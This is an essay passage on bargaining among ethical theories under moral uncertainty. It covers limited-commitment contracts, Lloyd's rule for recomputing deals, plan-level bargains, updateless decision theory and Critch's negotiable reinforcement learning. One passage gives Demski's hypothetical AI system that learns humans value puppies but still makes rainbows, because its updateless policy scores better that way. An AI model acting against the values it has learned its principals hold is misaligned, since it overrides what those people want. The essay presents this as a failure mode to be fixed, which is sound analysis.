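Economists have studied agreements that hold only while each party prefers staying in to leaving. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, model two households in a village with uncertain incomes. Whichever household has the better year helps the other, and no court enforces the arrangement. A household that refuses to help loses all future help and may also face a penalty, such as a reprimand from the village council. The households keep the same terms of sharing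 while both are willing to stay. When one would rather leave, the terms shift in its favour just enough to make it indifferent between staying and leaving.

In data from three Indian villages, this model predicted consumption better than a model in which households pool all their risks. It explained how a household's consumption responds to changes in its income, but not how consumption differs between richer and poorer households.

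Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, apply a similar idea to married couples, whose bargaining weights closely resemble those of delegates. Under full commitment, spouses fix their weights at marriage. Under no commitment, they renegotiate every period. Under limited commitment, a spouse's weight rises only when he or she would otherwise do better by leaving, and only by enough to make staying equally good. Using data on wages and working hours from 15 European countries, they rejected both full and no commitment in 11 of them. They could not reject limited commitment in any, though Greece was a marginal exception.

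None of these economists writes about ethical theories, so applying their rule to moral bargains extends their work. A delegate cannot walk out, but we can ask what its theory would gain if the agent abandoned the deal and bargained afresh. In Priorities at 90% credence, theory 1 would gain 90. Suppose theory 1 would also lose 60 if the agent broke the deal, perhaps because the agent has signed a contract with a penalty clause. Its delegate will then stay in if the time 2 purchases are worth at least 190 − 60 = 130 to theory 1. The smallest change that achieves this is to buy 30 E and 70 F instead of 100 F.

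A weaker form of binding would only compensate theory 2 for what it gave up at the start. Theory 2 would have ended with 430 without the deal, and the agent can bring it back to that level by buying about 84 E and 16 F.

| What the agent does at time 2, at 90% credence in theory 1 | Purchases at time 2 | Theory 1, both periods | Theory 2, both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the deal in full | 100 F | 1,100 | 1,100 |
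| Adjusts it, with a penalty of 60 for breaking it | 30 E, 70 F | 1,130 | 860 |
| Refunds theory 2's loss | 84 E, 16 F | 1,184 | 430 |
| Drops the deal | 90 E, 10 F | 1,190 | 380 |

The penalty rule gives theory 2 well over the 750 it could expect without deals. It also keeps the original terms when credences haven't changed, since at 50% theory 1 would gain only 50 by breaking the deal. The refund protects theory 2 against loss but gives its delegate little reason to make the deal.

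Without a penalty, the rule gives no protection in Priorities. Nothing follows time 2, so the deal unravels even at 50% credence. Ligon and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the households live forever or that breaking the agreement carries a penalty.

If the agent expects more pairs of choices like Priorities, future deals can take the place of a penalty. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, found that people who cannot commit will still share their risks fully in the long run if they are patient enough, but will always fall short if they are not. A rough moral version assumes that credences stay fixed and that one breach ends all future deals. At 50% credence in theory 1, each new deal is worth 350 to theory 1, and breaking the present one gains it 50. Its delegate will therefore keep the deal if there is at least a one-in-eight chance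 of another pair of choices after each one. At 90%, theory 1 can get most of what it values without a deal. Each new deal is worth only about 39 to it, and breaking the present one gains it 90, so the chance of another pair has to be at least about 70%. At certainty, future deals are worth nothing to theory 1, and only a penalty or a promise to another person would give its delegate a reason to keep the present one.

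A delegate whose theory gains credence only after the deal poses a further difficulty, because it has received nothing under the deal. *Intergenerational Insurance* (2024) examines a similar problem among people, where the young must support the old under a scheme that predates them. When the young would rather opt out, the scheme has to promise them more in their own old age. An agent could likewise offer the new delegate a larger say in later decisions in return for honouring the old deal, provided there are later decisions to make.

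She could also allow changes only when every delegate consents. In Priorities, that means keeping the whole deal, since each unit moved from F to E helps theory 1 and hurts theory 2. Larger bargains may leave little more room for change. Echenique and Pourbabaee (2024), in *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States*, study what happens when a random shock disturbs an agreement to share risks. If each person requires some minimum improvement before accepting new terms, the chance that a new agreement can satisfy everyone shrinks exponentially as the number of possible states of the world grows.

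## Recomputing the deal from present credences

Lloyd proposes that, at each choice, an agent should follow the deal her delegates would have struck if she had always had her current credences and evidence. The terms therefore change when her credences or evidence change. Otherwise, she follows the original deal, and in Priorities she buys 100 D and then 100 F.

To find the new terms, she imagines replaying every choice she has faced, including the present one. In each, she divides the resources she had at the time among the delegates in proportion to her current credences in their theories, and she lets the delegates know everything she knows today. They may spend their shares as they like or make contracts about later choices, and they believe that any contract extending beyond the present choice will be strictly enforced. She then makes the present choice as the delegates would make it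 in that imagined history. At her next choice, she discards this model and builds a new one.

A theory she has abandoned therefore no longer influences her choices, just as when she bargains from scratch. But delegates can still trade one choice for another, as they can when deals are binding.

### Learning a fact

Lloyd introduces the rule with a case about ordinary evidence, which he calls Risk. At time 1 an agent has 100 units to spend on G or H. There is a 20% chance that she will receive another 100 units at time 2, which she would have to spend on I or J. She has 50% credence in each of two theories, which value the totals as follows:

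Theory 1: 2g + h + i − 16j

Theory 2: g + 2h − 6i + j

The first purchase matters little, and the second matters more, especially under theory 1, which counts each unit of J as a serious harm. If the delegates make no deal and each spends half of whatever money is available, the expected score is 0 for theory 1 and 100 for theory 2.

Theory 1's delegate can do better by buying a kind of insurance. It spends its 50 units at time 1 on H, which theory 2 prefers, and in return theory 2's delegate promises to spend some of its half of the second payment, if it arrives, on I instead of J. When all of the first 100 units go to H, theory 1's delegate gains if the agent would buy more than 64.71 units of I, and theory 2's delegate gains if she would buy fewer than 85.71. Between those limits, any change that helps one delegate hurts the other, so Lloyd's bargaining rule gives the midpoint, 75.21.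 Theory 1's delegate would have bought 50 units of I anyway, so the insurance adds 25.21.

Suppose the second payment arrives. If the agent keeps the deal as made, she buys 75.21 I and 24.79 J. Lloyd calls this the Obvious Response and rejects it. If the agent had known at time 1 that the money was coming, theory 2's delegate would not have agreed to give up so much for what it got in return. With the payment certain, acceptable deals range only from 52.94 to 57.14 I, so Lloyd concludes that she should buy the midpoint, 55.04 I, and 44.96 J. The payout shrinks from 25.21 units to 5.04, a fifth as much, because a promised unit that is sure to fall due counts for five times as much in expectation as one with a 20% chance of falling due.

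His reason is that theory 1 should not benefit at time 2 because the agent lacked evidence at time 1. The same reasoning resolves Wei Dai's puzzle, since delegates who knew that the universe was small would never have traded away their influence over what happens in a small universe.

This is an odd way to treat insurance, though. A householder can collect after a fire only because nobody knew about it when she bought the policy. If her insurer could reprice the policy afterwards, it would owe her very little. In Risk, theory 1's delegate pays its whole premium at time 1, when the agent doesn't yet know whether the second payment will come. Four times in five the delegate gets nothing back, which is normal for insurance. But in the one case in five when its claim falls due, the agent recomputes the deal and cuts the payout by four-fifths.

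| What the agent does in Risk | Theory 1 expects | Theory 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no deal | 0 | 100 |
| Keeps the deal as made | 36 | 115 |
| Recomputes the deal if the money arrives | −33 | 143 |

Theory 1 would be better off with no deal. If its delegate foresaw the recomputation, it would refuse to buy the insurance, and both theories would lose the gains the original contract offered.

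Lloyd assumes for the sake of argument that, with enough evidence and good enough reasoning, the agent could have known at time 1 that the money was coming. This assumption suits Dai's puzzle, because the size of the universe was already fixed and better physics would have revealed it, but it suits a coin toss much less well. If the second payment depends on a coin that nobody has yet tossed, the agent's ignorance at time 1 is no failing, and it is hard to see how theory 1 has profited improperly. One could limit the rule to facts that the agent might have discovered earlier, but Lloyd's version has no such limit and gives the delegates all of the agent's present evidence.

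### Changing one's mind about ethics

Lloyd then applies the same treatment to moral credences. He thinks that if an agent has largely rejected a theory since its delegate made a contract, the delegate's rights under the contract should shrink accordingly. He gives no figures for such a change, but Priorities does.

The agent had 50% credence in each theory at time 1 and bought 100 D. By time 2 her credence in theory 1 is 90%. She now imagines that theory 1's delegate owned 90 of the 100 units in both periods and theory 2's delegate owned 10. If the delegates had made no deal, the agent would have bought 90 D and 10 E at time 1, then 90 E and 10 F at time 2. These purchases are worth 900 + 200 + 10 = 1,110 on theory 1 and 90 + 200 + 100 = 390 on theory 2.

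Both delegates can improve on this if all the money at time 1 goes to D and theory 1's delegate pays for the favour at time 2. If the agent buys *f* units of F at time 2 and spends the rest on E, the totals are:

Theory 1: 1,000 + 2(100 − f) + f = 1,200 − f

Theory 2: 100 + 2(100 − f) + 10f = 300 + 8f

Theory 1 scores at least its no-deal 1,110 if f is at most 90, and Theory 2 scores at least its no-deal 390 if f is at least 11.25. She picks the midpoint of that range, buying about 50.6 F and 49.4 E. She would buy 100 F if she kept the original deal and 10 F if she bargained afresh.

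Theory 2's delegate actually gave up 50 units of E at time 1. In the imagined history, it had only 10 units to give up. According to the agent's present credences, the other 40 should never have belonged to it. In return, it gets 40.6 units of F on top of the 10 it could have obtained by itself, which is a generous return for 10 units of E. The return is this large because, by theory 1's standards, each extra unit of D adds a lot of value, while moving a unit from E to F loses little.

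The same method works for any later credence. The table shows how many units of F the agent buys at time 2 after buying 100 units of D at time 1. It also shows the results of using Nash's product with equal exponents instead of Lloyd's bargaining rule.

| Credence in theory 1 at time 2 | Bargains afresh | Recomputes, Lloyd's bargaining rule | Recomputes, Nash's product | Keeps the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
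| 50% | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 65% | 35 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 20 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 10 | 51 | 51 | 100 |
| 95% | 5 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under Lloyd's bargaining rule, the terms change as soon as the agent's credence in theory 1 moves away from 50%, whereas under Nash's product the original deal survives until that credence reaches about 80%. Under both rules, theory 2's claim shrinks to zero as she becomes certain that theory 2 is false, even though she obtained D to that theory's detriment.

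The rule also helps a theory that gains credence late, such as the one that values only E and has 90% of her credence by time 2. When she recomputes, she gives that theory a delegate with 90 units in each period, and at least 90 of her units at time 2 go to E. The theory still gets none of the E that its share would have bought at time 1, because she has already spent that money.

### The advantage of being paid first

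When the agent recomputes what she owes, she cannot take back what she has already paid. Suppose at time 1 she has 50% credence in each theory and expects her credence in theory 1 to move to 90% or 10%, with equal chances. She follows the rule at both times, so she first buys 100 D.

If her credence in theory 1 rises to 90%, she buys 49.4 E and 50.6 F at time 2. Theory 1 ends with 1,149 and theory 2 with 705. If her credence falls to 10%, the imagined bargain is the mirror image of the one above, so the delegates would have bought only 50.6 D at time 1 and then 100 F. She has already bought 100 D, and the rule requires 100 F now, so each theory ends with 1,100.

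| What the agent does in Priorities | Credence rises to 90% | Credence falls to 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the deal | 1,100 and 1,100 | 1,100 and 1,100 | 1,100 and 1,100 |
| Recomputes the deal | 1,149 and 705 | 1,100 and 1,100 | 1,125 and 903 |
| Starts the deal, then bargains afresh | 1,190 and 380 | 1,110 and 1,020 | 1,150 and 700 |
| Bargains afresh throughout | 790 and 430 | 710 and 1,070 | 750 and 750 |

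*(Theory 1's score comes first in each pair.)*

If the agent loses credence in theory 2, recomputing the deal leaves that theory 395 worse off than keeping the deal would. If she loses credence in theory 1 instead, that theory loses nothing, because it received its whole benefit at time 1. The theories are otherwise symmetrical and began with equal credence, so theory 2 would have had the advantage if F had been on sale first and D second. Benefiting first is also an advantage in Risk, where theory 2's delegate collects its premium at time 1 and gains from the recomputation at time 2.

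This objection is about how the rule distributes the gains, not about waste. Both theories average much more than the 750 they would get if the agent bargained afresh throughout, and no other spending plan would raise both averages at once. Still, it is strange that a method meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence favours whichever one happened to be funded first.

Theory 2's delegate could protect itself by asking for some E at time 1. But the delegates don't see the danger, because Lloyd has them believe that the contract will be enforced. (They might not worry about it in any case if, as in his example of an oracle who reveals the true theory, each is certain that new evidence will vindicate its own.)

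### What the delegates believe about enforcement

At time 1, the delegates treat their contract as certain to be enforced, but at time 2 the agent may rewrite it. Lloyd denies that these conflict, because the delegates' belief is part of the model that determines what the agent should do at time 1. That model "goes out of date" once she has made that choice, and a new model determines what she should do at time 2.

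This shows that the rule never gives her contradictory instructions, but not that the delegates' beliefs are true. Lloyd elsewhere stipulates that delegates hold whatever credences about the future the agent's evidence best supports. An agent who has adopted his rule has very good evidence that she will recompute her contracts when her credences change. The rule nevertheless depends on the delegates believing in strict enforcement, which is an exception to his own stipulation. The delegates in Bostrom's parliament also have a false belief, about how their votes will be counted, and one could say that misleading imaginary people does them no harm, but that doesn't make Lloyd's rule consistent with his stipulation.

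If the delegates did understand the rule, theory 2's delegate would see at time 1 that the amount of F the agent buys later depends on her credences at time 2, not on what she buys now. Giving up E would gain it nothing, so it would insist on 50 units of E at time 1 and still receive its F at time 2. With the two credence shifts equally likely, theory 1 would average about 725 and theory 2 about 953, and theory 1 would be worse off than if the agent had never allowed deals.

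The problem arises even without a change of credence. If her credence were sure to stay at 50%, theory 2's delegate could keep its 50 E and still expect 100 F, which would leave theory 1 with 700 and theory 2 with 1,150. The agent buys 100 D at time 1 only because the delegate wrongly thinks its later reward depends on its earlier sacrifice.

Someone using the rule may not mind, since imaginary delegates never find out that the terms will be revised. But she knows what she will do at time 2. If she is reluctant to let theory 2 make a sacrifice on terms she expects to revise, Lloyd's footnote contains no reason for her to be comfortable with it.

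### Paying for purchases that never happened

To apply the rule, the agent needs a record of the choices she has faced but not of what she chose. Lloyd accepts this for an agent who disobeyed the rule earlier, because one can reproach her for disobeying.

That reason fails when the agent did nothing wrong. Suppose that in Priorities she starts with 10% credence in theory 1 and follows the rule at time 1, buying 50.6 D and 49.4 E. Her credence in theory 1 then jumps to 90%. In the imagined history, she bought 100 D at time 1, and theory 2's delegate supplied the last 10 units as a favour. She must now return the favour by buying 50.6 F, when a fresh bargain would have her buy only 10. Theory 1 therefore loses 40.6 points because of D that she never bought.

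A modified rule could use today's credences to decide who should have owned what, but count only the sacrifices that actually took place. When the agent's credence moves from 50% to 90%, this gives the same 50.6 F as before, since she did buy 100 D. When it moves from 10% to 90%, theory 2's delegate has given up nothing that its present share would have entitled it to, so theory 1's delegate owes it nothing. The agent would have to remember what she did as well as what she could have done. She still could not recover money she had already spent, so the advantage of being paid first would remain.

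Even without that extra record, the rule requires an enormous calculation, because the agent has to reconstruct a lifetime of earlier choices before making each new one. Lloyd makes two replies to the general charge that his theory is too complicated. The first is that rival theories are complicated too, particularly when they handle ethical theories that share no common scale. The second is that a correct account of what someone should do need not also be a practical method for working it out. He suggests that his theory could come with rough guidelines for everyday use, as many ethical theories do, but he leaves it to others to devise them. Until someone does, a person who changes her mind about ethics will know that her old deals have weakened, but she will be able to tell by how much only in simple cases like Priorities.

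### Later versions and the problem of savings

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and colleagues left out the recomputation rule when they developed the theory in 2025. Their switch to Nash's bargaining rule does not change the results for Risk or for Priorities at 90%.

Their decisionism limits the bargaining to plans that the agent can decide on now, so it would be hard to combine with the old rule. Once time 1 has passed, she can no longer decide what to buy then. At time 2 in Priorities, she can choose only between E and F, so she would in effect be bargaining afresh. To keep both ideas, one would have to use the imagined history to work out what the delegates owe one another before they bargain over the plans still open to her.

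A reader of Lloyd's online summary raised a different problem, about delegates who save. Suppose two delegates own $50 each. Theory 2's delegate spends its money at once, while theory 1's delegate invests, and its $50 grows to $100. If ownership always follows credence, an agent who still has 50% credence in each theory must give half of that $100 to the delegate who saved nothing. The delegates could agree beforehand to save together, but some theories value the future more than others, and their delegates would keep subsidising the rest.

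Letting savers keep everything is also unattractive. If the agent's credence in theory 1 fell to 10%, theory 1's delegate would still control all of her money. The reader wanted a theory that had lost nearly all its support to lose nearly all its resources too, including its investment gains.

The reader considered several compromises. One is to multiply each delegate's current share of the money by the ratio of the new credence in its theory to the old, then rescale the shares to total 100%. If theory 1's delegate holds 80% of the money when the agent's credence in its theory drops from 50% to 10%, it would keep about 31%, compared with 10% if ownership simply followed credence. But with three or more theories, the rescaling can take money from a theory whose credence hasn't changed. Another compromise is to add or subtract the change in credence directly, which would leave theory 1's delegate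 with 40%. This doesn't affect theories whose credence stays the same, but it could put a delegate who had already spent most of its money into debt. If theory 1's delegate had held only 20%, the same drop would leave it owing 20%.

The reader also suggested letting the delegates vote in advance on how their shares should respond to later changes in credence. Delegates of the more popular theories might write the rules to suit themselves, so the reader proposed that all the delegates vote without knowing how much credence or money each of them has. In Priorities, agreeing on rules in advance would at least let theory 2's delegate ask what it will receive if the agent stops believing in its theory, a question Lloyd's delegates overlook, before it gives up any E.

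## Bargaining once over a plan for every change of credence

Theory 2's delegate can raise that question before time 1 if the delegates bargain over more than purchases. On this view, they meet once, at the outset, and bargain over complete plans. A plan specifies what the agent will do now and after each credence shift that might occur. Each delegate scores a plan by its average result over the possible shifts, weighted by probability. The agent then carries out the plan they agree on, with no later renegotiation.

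Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call a bargain over many choices at once a "grand-world" bargain. They regard the largest version, which covers a whole life, as the most fundamental but completely impractical. That version includes only one set of credences, so a bargain that also plans for every way those credences could change is even larger.

### When the delegates share the agent's forecast

Suppose that in Priorities the agent's credence in theory 1 starts at 50% and is equally likely to rise to 90% or fall to 10%. A plan then specifies what she buys at time 1, what she buys at time 2 if her credence rises, and what she buys at time 2 if it falls.

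Suppose also that both delegates use her forecast. One plan is to buy 100 D and then 100 F whether her credence rises or falls. Moving one unit from F to E after a rise would give theory 1 one more point and theory 2 eight fewer. A rise has a chance of one half, so on average theory 1 would gain 0.5 and theory 2 would lose 4. The exchange is just as poor after a fall. Without a deal, each delegate would expect 750. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore 100 D followed by 100 F in both cases, which gives each theory 1,100. The agent makes the same purchases if she strikes the original deal and keeps it.

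The result is fairly general. A unit of F is worth ten points on theory 2 whether or not the agent still believes theory 2, so theory 2's delegate has no reason to want more F after one shift than after another. A plan that buys 60 F after a rise and 40 after a fall has the same average as one that buys 50 after both, and if each further unit is worth less than the last, both delegates prefer the steady plan. They have a reason to vary the purchases only if the shift comes with news about something else, such as prices. So the delegates agree on a plan that ignores changes of credence, even though it could respond to them, and an agent who is 90% sure of theory 1 at time 2 still spends everything on F.

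### An updateless agent

Bargaining over plans has the same structure as updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had in mind when he posed his puzzle about the size of the universe. The delegates evaluate a whole policy from one starting point. Later evidence determines which branch of the policy they follow, but it doesn't change how they evaluate the policy.

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) describes how this can go wrong for an agent that is supposed to learn what is valuable. His example is an AI system whose designers have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, puppies or rainbows, and consider them equally likely. Within seconds of starting, the system will find out which is right. A world full of puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and a world full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. If the system makes whichever one it learns humans value, it averages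 95. If it always makes rainbows, it averages 50. An updateless system will therefore act on what it learns.

But suppose each hypothesis also assigns value to what the system would have done in the other case. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". If humans value rainbows, always making rainbows now scores 200, because rainbows count in both possible worlds, so this policy averages 100. Acting on what the system learns still averages 95, so the updateless system makes rainbows even after it has discovered that humans want puppies.

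Demski's remedy is to have the hypotheses bargain over policies, with the disagreement point set at what an ordinary updating agent would do. The Nash solution then cannot give the puppy hypothesis less than it would get from the updating agent. In this example, no policy gives both hypotheses more than the updating agent would, so each gets the same amount as it would from that agent.

Ethical theories are often nosy in this sense. A theory on which animal suffering is bad implies that it is bad even when the agent no longer believes the theory. That is why, in Priorities, theory 2's delegate wanted as much F after a rise in credence as after a fall.

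### Delegates who expect to be proved right

So far the delegates have used the agent's own forecast, but it isn't obvious that they should. A delegate might be like a barrister, who can argue for a client while privately expecting to lose. Or it might believe its theory, and so expect the evidence to favour it. Lloyd's delegates normally go by the agent's evidence, but in his example of the oracle each is certain that its own theory will be vindicated.

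The example of the donor with $100 shows how much this matters. Suppose again that she will read the book about animals before she donates, and that it will move her from 50% credence in each theory to 90% in one or the other. Suppose also that, for now, she can fund only clinics or the sanctuary, not livestock vaccination.

The donor forecasts a 90% chance that the book will favour whichever theory is correct. A delegate certain of its theory therefore assigns a 90% chance to the shift in its favour. Dividing the money in proportion to her later credences would give each delegate an expected 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10, or 82. Giving everything to whichever theory she then finds more likely would give each an expected 0.9 × 100, or 90, so both vote for winner-takes-all.

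With livestock vaccination back on the list, the disagreement between the two forecasts gets sharper.

| What the donor does after reading the book | Each delegate expects, on her forecast | Each delegate expects, if certain of its theory |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinates livestock, whatever she now believes | 70 | 70 |
| Bargains afresh, under the three models compared earlier | 53 to 57 | 83 to 87 |
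| Splits the money between clinics and sanctuary by credence | 50 | 82 |
| Gives everything to the likelier theory's favourite | 50 | 90 |

If both delegates use the donor's forecast, they want the vaccination deal to hold, as before. If each is instead certain of its own theory, both would rather gamble on the book, and they would even prefer fresh bargaining to keeping the deal. The compromise then survives only if the book can't move her credence far. If it could move her credence no further than 65% or 35%, each delegate would expect 65 from the winner-takes-all gamble and prefer the 70 from the deal.

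There is a good argument for the second column of forecasts. If either the human-centred or the animal-centred theory is correct, winner-takes-all does better by that theory, on average, than vaccination does. The donor thinks that one of the two is correct, so she can expect winner-takes-all to do better by the correct one, and she doesn't need a common scale to see this. The average of 50 on her own forecast counts the full amount as a gain for the animal-centred theory even in cases where the sanctuary gets the money and that theory is false.

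A reader of Demski's essay objected that if both hypotheses are indifferent to which world they are in, the system should always make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if "half puppies, half rainbows" were the best description of what humans want. But he argued that it is wrong if the halves are credences about a single set of unknown true values, because always making rainbows then risks an avoidable disaster. The choice between the two kinds of delegate depends on the same question. Someone who regards her moral credences as something like a mixture of her own concerns has reason to use the shared forecast, while someone who thinks there is a right answer, and that the book is evidence about it, has reason to let each delegate assume that its theory is the answer.

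### Weights that follow the better predictor

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved a theorem about what parties with different beliefs will agree to. The parties he had in mind were people or states that share a machine. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green, though neither cares about the colour.

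If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this bet. A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's interests cannot make this bet. It always gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below one third, splits the cake if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice everything if her weight is above two thirds.

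Critch's theorem covers any sequence of observations and actions. A policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no Pareto improvement on it is possible, if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that every action makes this sum as large as possible:

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here P₁ is the probability that the first party's beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed so far, and E₁ is how much the first party would expect to get from the action. Each party's effective weight is its starting weight multiplied by the accuracy of its predictions, so influence moves towards the parties that predicted better.

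The proof starts from the fact that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. That sum is also the expected utility of a single agent who believes that a hidden coin toss, with chances w₁ and w₂, settled at the start which party was right about both the world and what to value. This agent does best by updating on what she sees, and her credence in each side of the coin changes exactly as the formula requires. With equal starting weights, the robot that sees red assigns Alice a weight of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so it gives Alice the cake.

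In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) note that when parties have the same beliefs, they always assign the same probability to what happens, so their weights never change. John Harsanyi had shown decades earlier that fixed weights are right for such parties. This explains the result for shared forecasts in Priorities, where the plan was the same after every shift. The weights do change when the delegates are certain of their theories. If the donor's delegates start with equal weights and the book raises her credence to 90%, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 against 0.5 × 0.1, or 90 to 10, which matches her new credences.

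The theorem does not specify the starting weights. Critch points out that a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, and that a usable theory must account for what each party could get without an agreement. This makes a large difference in Priorities.

| How the delegates choose the plan | At time 2, after a rise to 90% | At time 2, after a fall to 10% | Theory 1 and theory 2, after a rise |
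|---|---|---|---|
| Both share the agent's forecast | 100 F | 100 F | 1,100 and 1,100 |
| Each is certain of its theory; without a deal, each spends its own share | 100 F | 100 F | 1,100 and 1,100 |
| Each is certain of its theory; anti-utopia disagreement point | 56 E, 44 F | 100 F | 1,156 and 656 |
| Each is certain of its theory; equal starting weights | 100 E | 100 F | 1,200 and 300 |

*(The agent buys 100 D at time 1 under every plan. The first three rows use Nash's product with equal exponents.)*

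Even delegates who are certain of their theories do not always bet. Each side of a bet must be able to win something, but the original deal already gives theory 2 all the money at time 2, so a shift in its favour cannot win it more. In the second row, its delegate expects to own 90% of the later money anyway, so it has little to gain from any deal and concedes nothing further. Using the anti-utopia point removes this bargaining advantage. The agent then buys 56 E after a rise, quite close to the 49 E she would buy by recomputing the deal as Lloyd proposes, but here both delegates knew the terms in advance.

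Honouring a bet is harder than agreeing to it. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, stress that a policy of this kind is optimal when the parties judge it before the first action. Critch and Russell add that the parties must still be willing to uphold the contract once its bets have been settled. This is easier for a morally uncertain agent than keeping an ordinary deal, since the plan benefits the theory she has come to favour.

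### What an ethical theory predicts

Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of a cake, but the donor's two theories differ on what matters, so it is unclear what either theory could predict.

Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, answer that ethical theories predict moral intuitions. For example, someone who kills an animal should feel some guilt if animals' welfare counts and none if it doesn't. Hänni and Popper treat intuition as a possibly faulty measuring instrument and assume that the theories agree on every empirical matter. The theories can then differ only about what the agent will find when she consults her intuitions, and Critch's theorem applies. Each theory's weight changes according to how well it predicted the intuitions she has had.

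Moral intuitions may share a systematic error. Hänni and Popper imagine someone who has the intuition that it would be wrong to eat meat for dinner, and later that it would be wrong to eat it as a late-night snack. If she counted these as two independent pieces of evidence, she could drive her credence in a theory close to zero by repeatedly asking herself the same question. Suppose a defender of meat-eating thinks there is a 10% chance that human intuitions about animals are all mistaken in the same way. The two intuitions together then have a probability of about 10% on the defender's theory. If each intuition instead had an independent 10% chance of error, the two together would have a probability of 1%, and would count ten times as heavily against the theory.

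The predictions therefore depend a good deal on each theory's account of error. A utilitarian might hold that natural selection shaped our intuitions without regard to moral truth. On that account, utilitarianism and its rivals predict the same intuitions, so no intuition changes the weights, but then intuitions shouldn't change the agent's credences either. An agent who updates by the ordinary rules of probability must already think that the new evidence was more probable on one theory than on the other, and those probabilities are the forecasts that delegates who are certain of their theories would use. So someone who denies that ethical theories predict anything has to explain how she learns about ethics. She could answer that her moral views drift without responding to evidence, in which case delegates have nothing to bet on.

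Critch called the coin in his proof "merely a fiction", because it ties how the world works to what one ought to pursue, which philosophers usually regard as a confusion. He added that someone who acts roughly as the theorem requires might experience the shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question. The coin seems less fictional in the moral case, because there it stands for which theory is correct, which is what the agent is unsure about.

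### Old credences and the date of the meeting

A single bargain raises the worry that the agent's first credences will govern her forever, and with a shared forecast they do. A woman who was nearly sure of a strict religious ethic at twenty would still owe its delegate whatever the plan had promised at fifty, even though her credence in that ethic is now 2%.

If the delegates are certain of their theories, the worry mostly disappears. Suppose her credence in the ethic at twenty and its starting weight were both 99%. For her credence to fall to 2%, her later evidence must have been about 4,850 times more probable on the rival theories than on the ethic. The plan reduces the ethic's weight relative to its rivals by the same factor, so the weight also falls to 2%. Her early confidence still affects the weight, but no more than it affects her present credence.

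The date of the meeting is also a problem. In Priorities, delegates who share the agent's forecast and meet just before time 1 have her buy 100 F at time 2. If the same delegates first meet just after a rise to 90%, they have her buy 90 E and 10 F. One could say that they meet on the day the agent adopts the method, since any earlier meeting would be hypothetical. That is reasonable, but it means that two people with the same history and credences can have different duties because one took up moral bargaining a year sooner.

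Letting the weights move with the agent's credences helps here too. If theory 1 begins with half the weight and her credence in it rises to 90%, a unit of E then scores 2 on the weighted sum and a unit of F scores 1.9, so she buys E. She would also buy E if she started at time 2 with weights of 90 and 10. The starting date matters again if the delegates renegotiate the weights themselves, because what each could get without a deal has changed.

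### Theories nobody had thought of

A plan can cover only the changes that somebody has imagined. By time 2, the agent has most of their credence in the theory that values only E, but that theory had no delegate at the meeting because nobody had thought of it.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), study agents in this position, though theirs discover new facts about other players rather than new ethical theories. A "closed-minded" agent ignores the discovery and follows her old plan. An "open-minded" agent works out what probabilities she should have had at the start if she had thought of everything she has thought of now. From the plans that fit what she has already done, she then follows the one that would have been best on those probabilities.

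In Priorities, the open-minded rule treats the new theory as if it had taken part in the original bargain. Suppose the delegates share the agent's forecasts and bargain from the anti-utopia point, and she decides that she should have divided her credence equally among the three theories. Among the plans that begin with the 100 D she has already bought, the Nash solution has her buy about 52 E and 48 F at time 2. If she now had 90% credence in the new theory, Lloyd's recomputation would give it at least 90 E, whereas the open-minded rule uses only the credence she thinks it deserved at the start.

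An agent who reopens her plans in this way can be exploited. In Macé and colleagues' example, Alice plays a game of Chicken against an opponent who can predict what she will do. She plans never to swerve, so an ordinary opponent will swerve. She has not considered that some opponents might never swerve either. When this one doesn't, the possibility occurs to her, and if she decides she should have given it a probability above 10%, she swerves to avoid a crash. An ordinary opponent can foresee this and refuse to swerve to make her think of it. By analogy, someone who dislikes the donor's promise to the animal-centred delegate could try to release the donor from it by introducing her to a clever new theory. Macé and colleagues still prefer the open-minded agent, because her policy is the best one by the probabilities she endorses. They leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their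 values.

There is also no settled way to decide what credence the new theory should have had. Macé and colleagues mention a popular rule that keeps the old theories' credences in the same ratio, so theories 1 and 2 would still have equal credences after both fell to accommodate the new one. Critics reply that a discovery can itself favour one old theory over another. For instance, the new theory might account for everything that had made theory 1 attractive. *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows?* (2022) finds that arguments that all support the same rule for responding to evidence lead to several different rules for responding to new possibilities.

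The agent could instead reserve a seat from the start for "some theory I have not thought of". Many philosophers distrust such catch-all propositions, but de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that their case against the orthodox use of probability fails. In practice, the delegate in this seat would not know what to ask for. It could sensibly ask the agent to save its share of the money until she discovers the theory. But in Priorities she must spend each payment at once, so the delegate could do nothing.

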